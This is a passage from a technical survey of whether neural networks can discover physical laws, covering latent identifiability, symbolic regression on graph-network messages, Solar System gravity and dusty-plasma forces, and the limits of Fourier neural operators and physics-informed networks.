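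- Independent latents with normal distributions. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) proves that one type of JEPA then recovers the true variables up to a rotation. Each latent may still mix several variables, and *DSReg* (2026) argues that no criterion based only on the distribution of the latents can do better.
- Known actions or other side information. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) and *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) give conditions under which this separates the variables, up to their order and an invertible change to each one. A position $x$ might appear as $x^3$, but not mixed with the velocity.
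- Enough variety between systems. *Meta-iLaD* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a model can recover the parameters that differ between systems, up to their order, scale and zero point. Any surplus latents contain only noise. SciNet's pendulum latents look like this, with two nearly linear in the true parameters and one unused.

The shape of the latent space also matters. An angle returns to its starting value after a full turn, but a single latent on a line would have to jump from 360 degrees back to 0. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) recommends matching the latent space to the variables, for instance by using a circle for an angle. SciNet had this problem with quantum bits, where adding a third latent slightly reduced the error even though two parameters describe the state.

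Requiring the latents to change smoothly over time is a weaker assumption, but still useful. Huang, Cho and Chen (2024), in *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos*, found that the original video method produced latents that jumped as the object moved. They penalised the jumps and added a second constraint to stop the trajectories from collapsing into a small region. They could then find a pendulum's resting state and estimate its natural frequency from the latents. Neither result requires the textbook variables, because smooth, invertible changes of variables preserve resting states and frequencies.

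Smooth latents can still be far from textbook variables. For a single pendulum at angle $\theta$, Zhang and colleagues used symbolic regression to describe one latent from their smooth network:

$$z_0 = \big(0.27 - 0.15\sin(\theta+1.48)\big)\sin(2\theta-0.9) - 0.74\sin\theta - 0.26.$$

Sometimes a network can't distinguish two physical quantities, such as a spring's stiffness and the mass attached to it, because the observations don't contain enough information. *Interpreting Control Latents for System Identification via Conditional Flow Matching* (2026) notes that different systems can respond identically if the experiment doesn't disturb them enough. In that case, penalizing the latents can't help the network distinguish the systems.

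### Kepler's third law in the latents

The latent frequencies in *JEPA-Anything* follow Kepler's third law. On a log-log plot of frequency against semi-major axis $a$, the points fit a line with a slope of −1.4991 ($R^2$ = 0.99999999). Recoding isn't a problem for this result, because an invertible recoding leaves an orbit's period unchanged. The network's latent layer isn't especially narrow, though, since training divides the latent vector into roughly orthogonal blocks that together keep all its dimensions.

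But the inputs already contain this relation. In units where $GM = 1$, an orbit with $a = 1$ repeats every $2\pi$ units of time and one with $a = 4$ takes eight times as long. Their frequencies are 0.159 and 0.0199, which gives a slope of −1.5 on a log-log plot. Any latent calculated from the planet's current position and velocity repeats whenever the orbit does, so unless it is constant, its frequencies must be the orbital frequency or multiples of it.

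The planet's $x$ coordinate would therefore give the same slope, and so would the latents of a network with random weights. *JEPA-Anything* reports neither control. The researchers also obtained the semi-major axes separately and paired them with the frequencies, so the network didn't have to learn that the two were related.

A stronger test would measure the frequencies in the network's own rollouts, for orbits larger or smaller than any in training. Those frequencies would depend on what the network had learned, although a network that continued ellipses without calculating forces could still pass. Researchers could also look for latents that encode the semi-major axis $a$, change them so that $a$ becomes four times as large, and check whether the predicted orbit takes eight times as long.

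## Can equations be extracted from trained networks?

Computer programs were finding formulas in data long before anyone applied them to neural networks. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) traces this work back to BACON, which Pat Langley presented in 1977. BACON rediscovered Kepler's third law by searching for products and ratios of measurements that stay constant. In 2009, Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson used an evolutionary search called Eureqa to find energy formulas in recordings of swinging pendulums. *Discovering governing equations from data* (2015) introduced SINDy, a method by Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz. The researcher lists candidate terms, such as $x$, $v$, $x^2$ and $xv$, and SINDy finds the fewest terms whose weighted sum matches the observed rates of change. For a spring with $\omega_0 = 2$, it should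 find $\dot v = -4x$. It can't find an equation that needs a term missing from the list.

These programs work directly on measurements. More recently, researchers have trained a network on the measurements first and then searched for a formula that describes one part of the network.

### How symbolic regression searches

Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, describes PySR, an open-source program that evolves formulas. It works roughly as follows:

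1. Create several populations of short formulas from the input variables, constants and a list of allowed operations.
2. Change some formulas at random, for instance by swapping a plus for a times, adding a term or exchanging parts between two formulas.
3. Simplify the results and adjust their constants to reduce the error.
4. Favour the better formulas in the next round, and keep a record of the most accurate one at each level of complexity.

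Complexity is essentially a count of symbols. For example, $-0.282\,m_2\Delta y$ has a complexity of 5 because it contains one constant, two variables and two multiplications. Longer formulas can always fit at least as well, so the program returns a list of candidates and needs a rule for choosing among them.

The table shows some candidate formulas from *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020). The researchers found them with Eureqa, which searches in a similar way. The formulas describe a number that a graph network passes from one body to another in a two-dimensional simulation of gravity. The mass of the sending body is $m_2$, its relative position is given by $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$, and $r$ is the distance between the bodies. $\Delta y/r$ gives only a direction, so $\Delta y/r^3$ is an inverse-square force.

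| Candidate | Complexity | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| $0.0148$ | 1 | 1570 |
| $-7.32\,\Delta y/r$ | 6 | 1521 |
| $-184\,\Delta y/r^2$ | 8 | 914 |
| $-142\,m_2\Delta y/r^3$ | 12 | 160 |
| $(31.6\,\Delta x - 152\,m_2\Delta y)/r^3$ | 16 | 69 |
| $(3.61 + 20.9\,\Delta x - 154\,m_2\Delta y)/r^3$ | 18 | 42 |
| $(6.07 + 19.9\,m_2\Delta x - 154\,m_2\Delta y)/r^3$ | 20 | 18.4 |
| $0.162 + (5.62 + 20.3\,m_2\Delta x - 153\,m_2\Delta y)/r^3$ | 22 | 18.0 |

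Cranmer and colleagues choose the formula with the largest value of

$$-\frac{\Delta \ln(\text{error})}{\Delta(\text{complexity})},$$

which measures how much the error falls for each extra symbol. Going from complexity 8 to 12 gives $\ln(914/160)/4 = 0.44$, and going from 18 to 20 gives 0.42. The rule therefore narrowly prefers $-142\,m_2\Delta y/r^3$. This has the right dependence on mass and distance, but it omits the $\Delta x$ term, and its error is almost nine times that of the formula at complexity 20. The longer formula contains both directions, along with a term, $6.07/r^3$, that has no place in the law.

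### Why a message can become a force

The graph network that Cranmer and colleagues used computes its messages with one small network, $\phi^e$, and its accelerations with another, $\phi^v$. If $v_i$ lists the properties of body $i$, such as its position, velocity and mass, then

$$e_{ij} = \phi^e(v_i, v_j), \qquad \hat a_i = \phi^v\Big(v_i, \sum_{j\neq i} e_{ij}\Big).$$

In Newtonian mechanics, the message $e_{ij}$ would be the force and $\phi^v$ would divide the total force by the body's mass. Training rewards only correct accelerations, so the messages could in principle contain something else.

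Cranmer and colleagues explain why they often can't. Leave mass aside, and suppose the network's predictions are exact for any number of bodies. With a single neighbour, $\phi^v$ must turn the message $e_1$ into the force $f_1$. With two neighbours it must turn $e_1 + e_2$ into $f_1 + f_2$, so

$$\phi^v(e_1 + e_2) = \phi^v(e_1) + \phi^v(e_2).$$

A continuous function with this property is linear, so it multiplies its input by a matrix. If the message has as many components as the force, that matrix normally has an inverse, and the message is $e = Af$ for some matrix $A$.

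For example, suppose two neighbours exert forces of $(3,1)$ and $(-1,2)$, for a net force of $(2,3)$. A network could send the sum and difference of each force's components, giving messages of $(4,2)$ and $(1,-3)$. These add up to $(5,-1)$, from which $\phi^v$ can recover $(2,3)$. If the messages were the cubes of the components, $\phi^v$ couldn't recover the net force, because different net forces can have the same sum of cubes. Adding the messages therefore rules out the nonlinear recodings that leave an ordinary network's latents unidentifiable.

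The argument leaves $A$ undetermined, so the messages may be rotated, stretched or sheared versions of the forces, and the strength of the force can't be recovered from them without $\phi^v$. If the number of bodies never changes, the network can also add a constant to every message and subtract the total later. The messages also don't determine how the receiving body's mass enters the law. Under gravity that mass cancels, so a network can leave it out, and the formulas in the table contain only $m_2$.

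If the messages have 100 components and the force has two, $\phi^v$ can ignore 98 directions, and the messages can contain anything along them. Cranmer and colleagues compared four ways of training the network:

- Standard: 100 components and no restriction.
- Bottleneck: two components for simulations in a plane and three for simulations in space.
- L1: 100 components, with a penalty on their absolute size.
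- KL: 100 components, with the penalty that SciNet applies to its latents.

The table gives the $R^2$ between the most important message components and the best linear combination of the true forces, and whether symbolic regression recovered the law.

| Force | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges, 2D | 0.02, no | 0.95, yes | 0.00, no | 0.19, no |
| Charges, 3D | 0.01, no | 0.98, yes | 0.00, no | 0.43, no |
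| $1/r$, 2D | 0.00, no | 1.00, yes | 1.00, yes | 0.80, yes |
| $1/r$, 3D | 0.00, no | 1.00, yes | 1.00, yes | 0.33, yes |
| $1/r^2$, 2D | 0.00, no | 0.99, yes | 0.99, yes | 0.77, no |
| $1/r^2$, 3D | 0.00, no | 0.99, yes | 0.98, yes | 0.21, no |
| Springs, 2D | 0.03, no | 1.00, yes | 1.00, yes | 0.88, yes |
| Springs, 3D | 0.04, no | 1.00, yes | 1.00, yes | 0.21, yes |
| Laws recovered | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

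Prediction error was a poor guide to these results. For charges in 3D, the L1 network predicted slightly better than the bottleneck network (an error of 0.94 against 0.99), yet its main messages were almost unrelated to the forces. The recoveries also depended on the search program. PySR produced the results in the table, while Eureqa gave an incorrect formula for 3D springs with the KL penalty, $0.57\,\Delta y + 0.32\,\Delta z$.

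The bottleneck requires the researcher to know the dimension of the force. In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) removed this requirement by starting with wide messages and pruning components during training. They recovered all four laws they tried, including the one for charges. *Symbolic Graph Networks for Robust PDE Discovery from Noisy Sparse Data* (2026) applies message extraction to partial differential equations, with messages between points in space.

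The network also makes the search much smaller. If there are a billion candidates for the message formula and a billion for the update formula, a direct search would cover $10^{18}$ combinations. If the two parts of a trained network can be fitted separately, the search covers only two billion candidates. When Cranmer and colleagues ran Eureqa directly on a six-body simulation, it found only a meaningless formula that fitted badly.

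### A formula for dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues then tried a problem with no known answer. Dark matter gathers into clumps called halos, and they wanted to predict how much denser than average the matter around each halo is. They trained a graph network with the L1 penalty on a simulated universe with 215,854 halos. Only one of the 100 message components carried information, and the extracted formula was

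$$\hat\delta_i = a + \frac{T_i}{b + c\,M_i}, \qquad T_i = \sum_{j\neq i} \frac{M_j + d}{k + (r_{ij}/s)^{p}}.$$

Here $\hat\delta_i$ is the predicted excess density, $T_i$ is the total contribution of the other halos, $M_i$ and $M_j$ are halo masses, and $r_{ij}$ is the distance between halos $i$ and $j$. The other letters are fitted constants. The formula's average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula the researchers designed by hand from the total mass within a fixed distance.

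The new formula is more similar to the old one than it looks. The fitted exponent $p$ is 20.3, so a halo's contribution stays nearly constant up to a certain distance and then drops sharply, from about 89 per cent of its full value at 10 per cent below that distance to 13 per cent at 10 per cent above it. The sum therefore works much like adding up the mass inside a sphere. The network had to predict a density smoothed over each halo's surroundings, which may explain the cutoff. The formula usefully summarizes where halos lie in one simulation, but it doesn't describe how they move.

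### Gravity from the Solar System

Cranmer and colleagues' force experiments used simulations with known masses. Lemos and colleagues instead used 33 years of positions from NASA's Horizons service for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. They trained a network on the first 30 years and tested it on the last three, without giving it any of the masses.

They built in a good deal of mechanics:

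- Each body has a single adjustable number, and its acceleration is the total force on it divided by that number. This is Newton's second law.
- The forces between two bodies are equal and opposite, which is his third law.
- Forces act between pairs, add up and depend on relative positions.
- Training used randomly rotated copies of the data, which encouraged the network to treat all directions alike.

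The network had to learn a number for each body and the force between two bodies as a function of their relative position and their numbers. These numbers represent masses because of Newton's third law. If two bodies pull on each other with equal force, their accelerations are inversely proportional to their masses, so the ratio of their numbers has to match the ratio of their masses.

On the test years, the squared relative error in acceleration was about 0.2 per cent, which corresponds to a typical error of about 4.5 per cent. The inferred masses were off by 9.1 per cent on average. PySR then tested over a hundred million formulas on 500 samples of the learned force, and the one with the best score was

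$$\vec F = -\frac{G M_1 M_2}{r^3}\,\vec r,$$

with a value of $G$ close to the true one.

When Lemos and colleagues replaced the force network with this formula and refitted the masses, the average mass error fell to 1.6 per cent. The largest errors were for bodies that hardly affect any others, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. With the new masses, the formula predicted the three test years as well as Newtonian gravity with the correct masses. The original network's predicted orbits had drifted from the true ones within months.

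This does recover the force law, but the data made the task easier than raw observations would have. The orbits in Horizons come from a gravitational model that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory fits to observations, so they already follow the law, with small corrections for relativity. *Celestial Machine Learning* (2023) has a similar limitation. It reports that AI Feynman, another symbolic regression program, recovered the elliptical orbit of Mars from the Rudolphine tables, which Kepler had based on his own elliptical orbits. Transforming the angles and restricting the search also helped.

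### Unknown forces in a dusty plasma

A stronger test is a system whose forces nobody fully knows, such as a dusty plasma, an electrically charged gas with small particles floating in it. Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues studied one at Emory University in *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas* (2023, published in PNAS in 2025). They suspended plastic particles about a hundredth of a millimetre wide in argon plasma and tracked them in three dimensions, 200 times a second. Each of their five experiments used 9 to 18 particles.

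The particles repel one another because they carry negative charge, but ions also stream downwards past each particle and leave a positively charged wake below it. The wake can attract a lower particle, while the lower particle still repels the upper one. These forces are non-reciprocal (not equal and opposite) because the particles exchange momentum with the surrounding plasma.

Yu and colleagues modelled each particle's horizontal acceleration as the sum of three terms:

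$$\ddot{\vec\rho}_i = \sum_{j\neq i} f_{ij}\,\hat\rho_{ij} + \vec f_i^{\,\text{env}} - \gamma_i\,\dot{\vec\rho}_i.$$

Here $\vec\rho_i$ is the horizontal position, $f_{ij}$ is the push from particle $j$ divided by particle $i$'s mass, $\vec f_i^{\,\text{env}}$ is the effect of the surroundings and $\gamma_i$ measures drag. Each term has its own network. According to Emory University's *AI Reveals Unexpected New Physics in Dusty Plasma* (2025), the team spent more than a year working out this structure.

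The model predicted accelerations with an $R^2$ above 0.99 on test data in all five experiments. Ilya Nemenman, one of the researchers, told the university that they could describe the forces "with an accuracy of more than 99%". If he meant the $R^2$, that description is generous, because an $R^2$ of 0.99 leaves a typical error of about a tenth of the standard deviation in acceleration.

A model can also predict the total accurately while getting the separate terms wrong. Yu and colleagues therefore estimated each particle's mass from its drag and again from its interactions, and the two estimates agreed well. In the learned forces, two similar particles pushed each other equally hard when they floated at the same height. When one floated above the other, one push was about twice as strong as the other at the closest distances.

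The team didn't run symbolic regression on the learned forces. They fitted a known formula for charges in a plasma to particles at the same height:

$$F = \frac{A}{\rho}\left(\frac1\rho + \frac1\lambda\right)e^{-\rho/\lambda},$$

where $\rho$ is now the horizontal distance, $A$ depends on the two charges, and $\lambda$ is the screening length, which sets how quickly the force fades. Two results contradicted common assumptions. The screening length varied almost threefold between pairs of particles, although theory usually treats it as a property of the plasma alone. Charge should grow as mass to the power 1/3, but the fitted power ranged from 0.30 to 0.80 and rose with gas pressure. For a particle four times as heavy, the usual theory predicts 1.6 times the charge, while a power of 0.80 gives 3.0 times.

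To check that the method wasn't creating these differences, Yu and colleagues applied it to a simulation that followed the usual rule for charge, and it recovered the charges well. The result for charge is therefore probably real, though its cause is unknown. Collisions between ions and gas atoms probably don't explain it, because they should push the power below 1/3. The screening result is less certain, because the formula misfits the learned forces systematically and ignores the wakes. Yu and colleagues say that the wakes could make the screening length appear to depend on particle size.

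The team measured an unknown force and found that existing theory was wrong about some of its properties. That describes the work more accurately than Emory University's claim that the team discovered "new physical laws". The team still has no compact formula for the whole force.

### The structure that researchers supply

The graph networks that recovered force laws all had much of mechanics built in. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that nobody can discover a theory without some assumptions. Their result shows that orbital data can determine the force law and most of the masses once Newton's other laws are assumed. It doesn't contradict the failures of transformers trained on orbits, because the transformers had to find the bodies' interactions without those assumptions.

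The plasma study shows that built-in assumptions can help or harm. Yu and colleagues assumed that forces act between pairs and add up, but they did not assume Newton's third law. Lemos and colleagues did assume it, which made the Solar System's masses recoverable. In the plasma, the same assumption would have prevented the network from representing non-reciprocal forces, which are one of the plasma's main features.

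### When several formulas fit

The method used to select a formula also affects the result. Lemos and colleagues allowed PySR to use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, with distance as one of the inputs, so it could return $r^2$ but not $r^{2.001}$. Over a 10,000-fold range of distances, replacing one with the other changes the relative strength of the force by less than 1 per cent. This is well within the network's typical error, so the preference for a simple exponent came from the search.

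A long forecast can sometimes distinguish between formulas that fit the network equally well. If the exponent were 2.001 instead of 2, Mercury's ellipse would turn by about 2 degrees over the three test years. Lemos and colleagues forecast those years with each of their best candidates, and Newton's formula had the lowest error. They regard PySR's output as a short list for scientists to test further, which seems right.

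### Does the formula describe the network?

An extracted formula often predicts better outside the training range than the network it came from. Cranmer and colleagues repeated the dark matter experiment without the densest fifth of the halos and obtained the same form of equation. The network's average error rose from 0.063 on the training halos to 0.142 on the excluded ones, while the formula's rose from 0.081 to 0.089. This makes the formula more useful, but it also means that the network wasn't calculating that formula outside its training range.

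Tan and colleagues found a similar difference in the chaotic Lorenz system. They took one trajectory and converted its three variables into a much larger set of measurements. They trained a network to compress the measurements and predict their rates of change, then used PySR to find formulas for the network's central part. These formulas differed from the true Lorenz equations, partly because the network had learned different coordinates, but they produced the same two-lobed pattern of motion. The network was more accurate on its training trajectory, but the formulas had a much lower average error on 200 others. Tan and colleagues suggest that the network had learned piecewise heuristics.

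In such cases, searching for a short formula has added some generality that the network lacked. The formula is evidence about the network only for inputs where the two agree. Researchers can check where they agree by replacing part of the network with the formula and comparing the outputs, which SymTorch makes easy. In the Lorenz experiment, the replacement introduced errors that further training reduced.

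Formulas for messages are still better evidence than formulas fitted to a network's final predictions, like those that Vafa and colleagues found for their transformer. In Cranmer and colleagues' design, one body can affect another's predicted acceleration only through a message. When a two-component message matches the true force with an $R^2$ of 0.99, the network must be using that information, whereas a probe can detect information that a network doesn't use. The match doesn't establish that the network would compute the right force at a distance absent from its training data.

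## What do neural operators and physics-informed networks learn about differential equations?

Researchers train two main kinds of network on the partial differential equations that describe heat, fluids and waves. A neural operator learns from solved examples, such as pairs of an initial flow and a later one, usually without being given the equation, so it could discover something about the law. A physics-informed network is given the equation, often with no solved examples, and has to find a solution that satisfies it.

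### Heat flow as a set of multipliers

The heat equation is a good place to start because it has an exact solution. For the temperature $u$ along a ring of circumference $2\pi$, it is

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = \nu\,\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2},$$

where $\nu$ sets how quickly heat spreads. Any smooth pattern of temperature on the ring is a sum of waves, and a wave's frequency $k$ is the number of cycles it completes on the way round. Under the heat equation, each wave keeps its shape and shrinks by a factor of $e^{-\nu k^2 t}$ in time $t$.

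With $\nu = 0.1$ and $t = 1$, the factors for $k = 1$, 2 and 3 are 0.905, 0.670 and 0.407. A starting pattern of $\cos x + \cos 3x$ therefore becomes $0.905\cos x + 0.407\cos 3x$. Splitting the pattern into waves, multiplying each wave by its factor and adding the results solves the equation exactly.

### Inside a Fourier neural operator

Li, Kovachki and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations*, designed a network around the same three operations, with multipliers that it learns from data. A small network first turns the value at each grid point into a list of numbers, called channels. Four layers then process the channels, and each layer works as follows:

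1. It splits every channel into waves with a Fourier transform.
2. It keeps the lowest frequencies and discards the rest. Li and colleagues kept 12 in each direction.
3. It multiplies the channels' values at each frequency $k$ by a learned matrix $R_k$.
4. It adds the waves up again to return to the grid.
5. It adds a local term, which is the original channels at each point multiplied by a learned matrix $W$. This lets some fine detail through.
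6. It applies a simple nonlinear function at each point, such as replacing negative numbers with zero.

In symbols, a layer turns $v$ into

$$v_{\text{new}}(x) = \sigma\Big(W v(x) + \mathcal F^{-1}\big(R\cdot \mathcal F v\big)(x)\Big),$$

where $\mathcal F$ is the Fourier transform and $\sigma$ the nonlinear function. Another small network converts the final channels into the answer. Without the nonlinear function, a wave of one frequency could never produce a wave of another, as happens constantly in a turbulent fluid.

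### What the learned weights can reveal

Suppose we reduce the network to one layer with one channel, remove the local term and the nonlinear function, and train it on solutions of the heat equation. The best value of $R_k$ is then exactly $e^{-\nu k^2 t}$. If training gives $R_1 = 0.905$, $R_2 = 0.670$ and $R_3 = 0.407$ for $t = 1$, then $-\ln R_k$ is 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. These values grow as $k^2$, which is characteristic of diffusion, and the first is $\nu$.

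Other laws have different multipliers. If a pattern travels round the ring at speed $\beta$ without changing shape, the exact multiplier is $e^{-i\beta k t}$, which moves a wave without shrinking it. *Learning the solution operator of standing waves with a Fourier neural operator* (2026) gives an example from water waves, where the exact multiplier for a flat surface is $|k|$.

The multipliers can leave some quantities undetermined. The heat multiplier depends only on the product $\nu t$, so the researcher has to know the time between input and output to find $\nu$. Also, after one unit of time, a pattern moving at speed 30 ends up in the same place as one moving at 4.87, because the faster one has gone round the ring four more times.

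A full Fourier neural operator is much harder to interpret. With a local term, the multiplier for a retained frequency is $W + R_k$, so $R_k$ alone gives the wrong rate. With many channels and several nonlinear layers, different sets of weights can produce the same outputs, and no single $R_k$ has to match anything in the equation. *SGNO* (2026) brings the design closer to the equation by learning $\Lambda_k$ in multipliers of the form $e^{\Lambda_k}$. For the heat equation, $\Lambda_k$ would be $-\nu k^2 t$. The layers also contain a nonlinear correction, so inferring the equation from $\Lambda_k$ still requires care.

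It is usually safer to measure how the whole network responds to a change in its input. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Can Data-Driven Dynamics Reveal Hidden Physics?*, calculated how strongly the output at one point depends on the input at every other point. For a simple wave equation, they could compare the result with an exact formula, in which the strongest influences form arcs.

The Fourier neural operator reproduced the arcs but added scattered spots of false influence. A transformer produced a cleaner pattern despite a slightly higher prediction error (3.00 per cent against 2.77), so a lower error didn't mean a more faithful representation of how waves spread. Two networks that represent functions by coefficients instead of grid values missed the pattern. The Fourier operator's spots may matter less than they seem to, because a disturbance at a single point contains very high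 frequencies that the training inputs may have lacked.

*Physics-informed fine-tuning of foundation models for partial differential equations* (2026) describes neural operators as specialised to the problem they were trained on. In the simplified example, doubling $\nu$ should change the first multiplier from 0.905 to 0.819, but the trained layer would still use 0.905. A network can adapt only if $\nu$ can be determined from its input, for instance from several earlier frames, as in physics foundation models such as Walrus.

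### One set of weights on different grids

A computer represents the continuous quantity in a differential equation by its values at a finite number of points. A Fourier neural operator's weights apply to frequencies instead of grid points, so the same network can run on any regular grid. Li and colleagues called the operator discretization-invariant and reported that its error stayed consistent at every resolution they tried.

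The usual definition of discretization invariance is weaker than that. It requires only that the network's output approach a fixed limit as the input grid becomes ever finer (Subedi and Tewari, 2026, *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?*). It does not limit how much the outputs can differ on the grids that people use.

Replacing the negative values of $\cos 3x$ with zero and averaging the result over the grid gives 0.302 on 8 points, 0.314 on 16 and 0.317 on 32. The exact value is 0.318. The operation passes the test because the averages converge, but each grid gives a different answer.

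The differences come from aliasing, the same effect that spoils translation symmetry in image classifiers. Squaring $\cos 3x$ shows it more clearly:

$$\cos^2 3x = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cos 6x.$$

The new wave of frequency 6 looks like one of frequency 2 on a grid of 8 points, as in the earlier example with 8 pixels, but it appears correctly on 16 points. The table shows the squared function at the first few points of the 16-point grid. The 8-point grid includes only every other value.

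| Position $x$ | True value | Wave inferred from 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $\pi/8$ | 0.146 | 0.854 |
| $\pi/4$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $3\pi/8$ | 0.854 | 0.146 |
| $\pi/2$ | 0 | 0 |

The error then spreads to the next layer. If that layer has the heat multipliers for $\nu = 0.1$ and $t = 1$, it multiplies the wave by 0.027 on the fine grid, where the frequency is 6, and by 0.670 on the coarse grid, where the frequency appears to be 2. The same weights therefore produce $0.014\cos 6x$ on the fine grid and $0.335\cos 2x$ on the coarse grid.

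Bartolucci, de Bézenac and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Equivalent Neural Operators*, propose a stricter standard than convergence, that any two grids fine enough to represent the input and output functions must give exactly the same function. Squaring meets this standard if the output grid has twice as many points as the input grid. In the Fourier neural operator, multiplying by $R_k$ also meets it, but the nonlinear function generally doesn't. Replacing negative values with zero creates a sharp corner, which contains arbitrarily high frequencies, so no finite grid can represent the result exactly.

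One remedy, the convolutional neural operator, applies the nonlinear function on a finer grid and then removes the frequencies that the original grid can't represent. Bartolucci and colleagues trained it and two other networks on randomly generated functions with frequencies up to 30, which need 61 grid points. When they changed the grid, the Fourier neural operator and an ordinary convolutional network gave inconsistent outputs. The convolutional neural operator stayed consistent on finer grids, but it too failed on coarser ones, which can't represent the input.

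This inconsistency also damages physical structure. Among four Fourier neural operators trained to different degrees of consistency, the inconsistency between grids ranged from 10 to 99 per cent, and the error in translation equivariance rose closely with it, from 11 to 104 per cent. The random functions followed no physical law, though, so the experiment tests whether a network represents a single continuous operator, which could still be the wrong one.

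### Tests on finer grids

The best-known claim about Fourier neural operators is that they can do zero-shot super-resolution, which means predicting accurately on a finer grid than any used in training. Li and colleagues trained a network on fluid flows recorded on a 64 × 64 grid and ran it on a 256 × 256 grid. The 2025 review *Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Neural Operators for Parametric PDEs* still lists this ability as an advantage of the design.

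*The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators* (Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues, 2025) tested the claim on three standard problems. One was Darcy flow, in which the network is given a map of how easily fluid passes through a material and predicts the resulting steady state. The table gives the mean squared error in units of $10^{-4}$, averaged over three training runs.

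| Training grid | Tested on 16 × 16 | 32 × 32 | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 3.6 | 6.8 | 12 | 20 |
| 32 × 32 | 8.2 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| 64 × 64 | 14 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 6.4 |
| 128 × 128 | 18 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 2.7 |

Each network did best on the grid it was trained on. On the finest grid, the network trained on the coarsest grid had more than seven times the squared error of the network trained on the finest. Testing a network on a coarser grid than it was trained on was just as harmful.

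A finer grid has more points and can also contain higher frequencies. Sakarvadia and colleagues tested these two effects separately. In one test, they removed all frequencies above 8 from the data and changed only the number of points. The networks still produced false waves above frequency 8. In the other test, they kept a 128 × 128 grid and changed which frequencies the data contained, and the errors rose sharply at high frequencies.

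If a network fails when only the number of points changes, its calculation is tied to its grid, because the physical problem is the same. Predicting new frequencies requires knowledge that the training data didn't supply directly. The heat equation provides that knowledge, because $e^{-\nu k^2 t}$ gives the multiplier for every frequency $k$. A Fourier neural operator stores a separate matrix for each frequency, and nothing in the design makes the matrices follow a common formula. Training on frequencies up to 8 therefore leaves the matrix for frequency 20 undetermined.

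Average error can hide this weakness when high frequencies carry little energy. In the turbulent flow data, most of the energy is in the low frequencies, so methods that ignored the high ones still had low average errors. This may partly explain why early demonstrations looked so convincing. False detail can still build up over successive steps of a rollout, as Sakarvadia and colleagues observed.

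### Remedies, and a limit on them

Sakarvadia and colleagues tried several proposed remedies:

- Adding a penalty for violating the known equation made the test error worse on all three problems, and a larger weight on the penalty made it worse still.
- The convolutional neural operator and a related method called CROP work internally at a fixed resolution. They predicted the low frequencies well but the higher ones poorly or not at all.
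- Applying the nonlinear function on a finer grid inside a Fourier neural operator reduced one source of aliasing, but the network still failed on unfamiliar grids.

Training on a mixture of resolutions, mostly coarse, did give low errors on all the grids, though the network was then no longer predicting at a resolution it had never seen. For Darcy flow, the mixture took up 0.02 gigabytes, compared with 0.54 for a dataset at the finest resolution. Mixing only two resolutions helped mainly on those two. Errors also varied widely in size between types of computer chip, but mixed training did best on all of them.

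Subedi and Tewari prove that no method can succeed in every case. If a network learns the output only at coarse grid points, many different operators agree at those points and disagree between them. For inputs whose size always lies between $a$ and 1, and a test grid $m$ times as fine, they construct a simple linear problem in which any method can be left with a mean squared error of at least

$$\frac{a^2}{4}\left(1 - \frac1m\right).$$

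With $a = 0.8$ and $m = 4$, this is 0.12 no matter how many examples the method receives. One example is enough for the method to learn the problem perfectly on the coarse grid.

The proof allows the output to jump arbitrarily between grid points. Subedi and Tewari show that if the true and predicted outputs can change only gradually from one point to the next, a small error on a coarse grid does limit the error on a finer one. Solutions of the heat equation are smooth, so the theorem doesn't rule out all super-resolution. It shows that inferring the values between grid points requires some assumption, and a differential equation is a much stronger assumption than smoothness.

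### Physics-informed networks start with the law

A physics-informed network takes a position $x$ and a time $t$ as input and outputs a value $\hat u(x,t)$. The network is a continuous function, so it needs no grid. Software can calculate its exact derivatives, so the network can be checked against an equation at any point.

Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, tested the method on convection, in which a pattern moves at speed $\beta$ without changing. The equation and starting pattern were

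$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + \beta\frac{\partial u}{\partial x} = 0, \qquad u(x,0) = \sin x,$$

so the exact solution is $\sin(x - \beta t)$. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{N_u}\sum_i \big(\hat u(x_i,0) - \sin x_i\big)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{N_f}\sum_j r(x_j,t_j)^2 + B, \qquad r = \hat u_t + \beta\,\hat u_x.$$

The first sum compares the network's output with the starting pattern. In the second, $r$ is how much the output violates the equation at a randomly chosen point, and $\lambda$ is a weight. The subscripts $t$ and $x$ mark derivatives. The last term, $B$, penalizes any mismatch between the two ends of the ring. The formula contains no later values of $u$, so the network must learn the motion from the equation.

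The formula contains both the speed and the form of the law, so success shows only that the network has solved the equation for one starting pattern, not that it has discovered either. Li and colleagues point out that a new starting pattern requires new training, whereas a trained neural operator can process it immediately.

### Why fast convection is hard

The standard method failed even on this simple problem when the pattern moved quickly. The table gives the relative errors that Krishnapriyan and colleagues found for the standard method and for one they called curriculum regularization. The latter trains the network at a low speed first, then at successively higher speeds, starting each time from the weights learned at the previous speed.

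| Speed $\beta$ | Standard training | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 90% | 2.0% |
| 40 | 96% | 5.3% |

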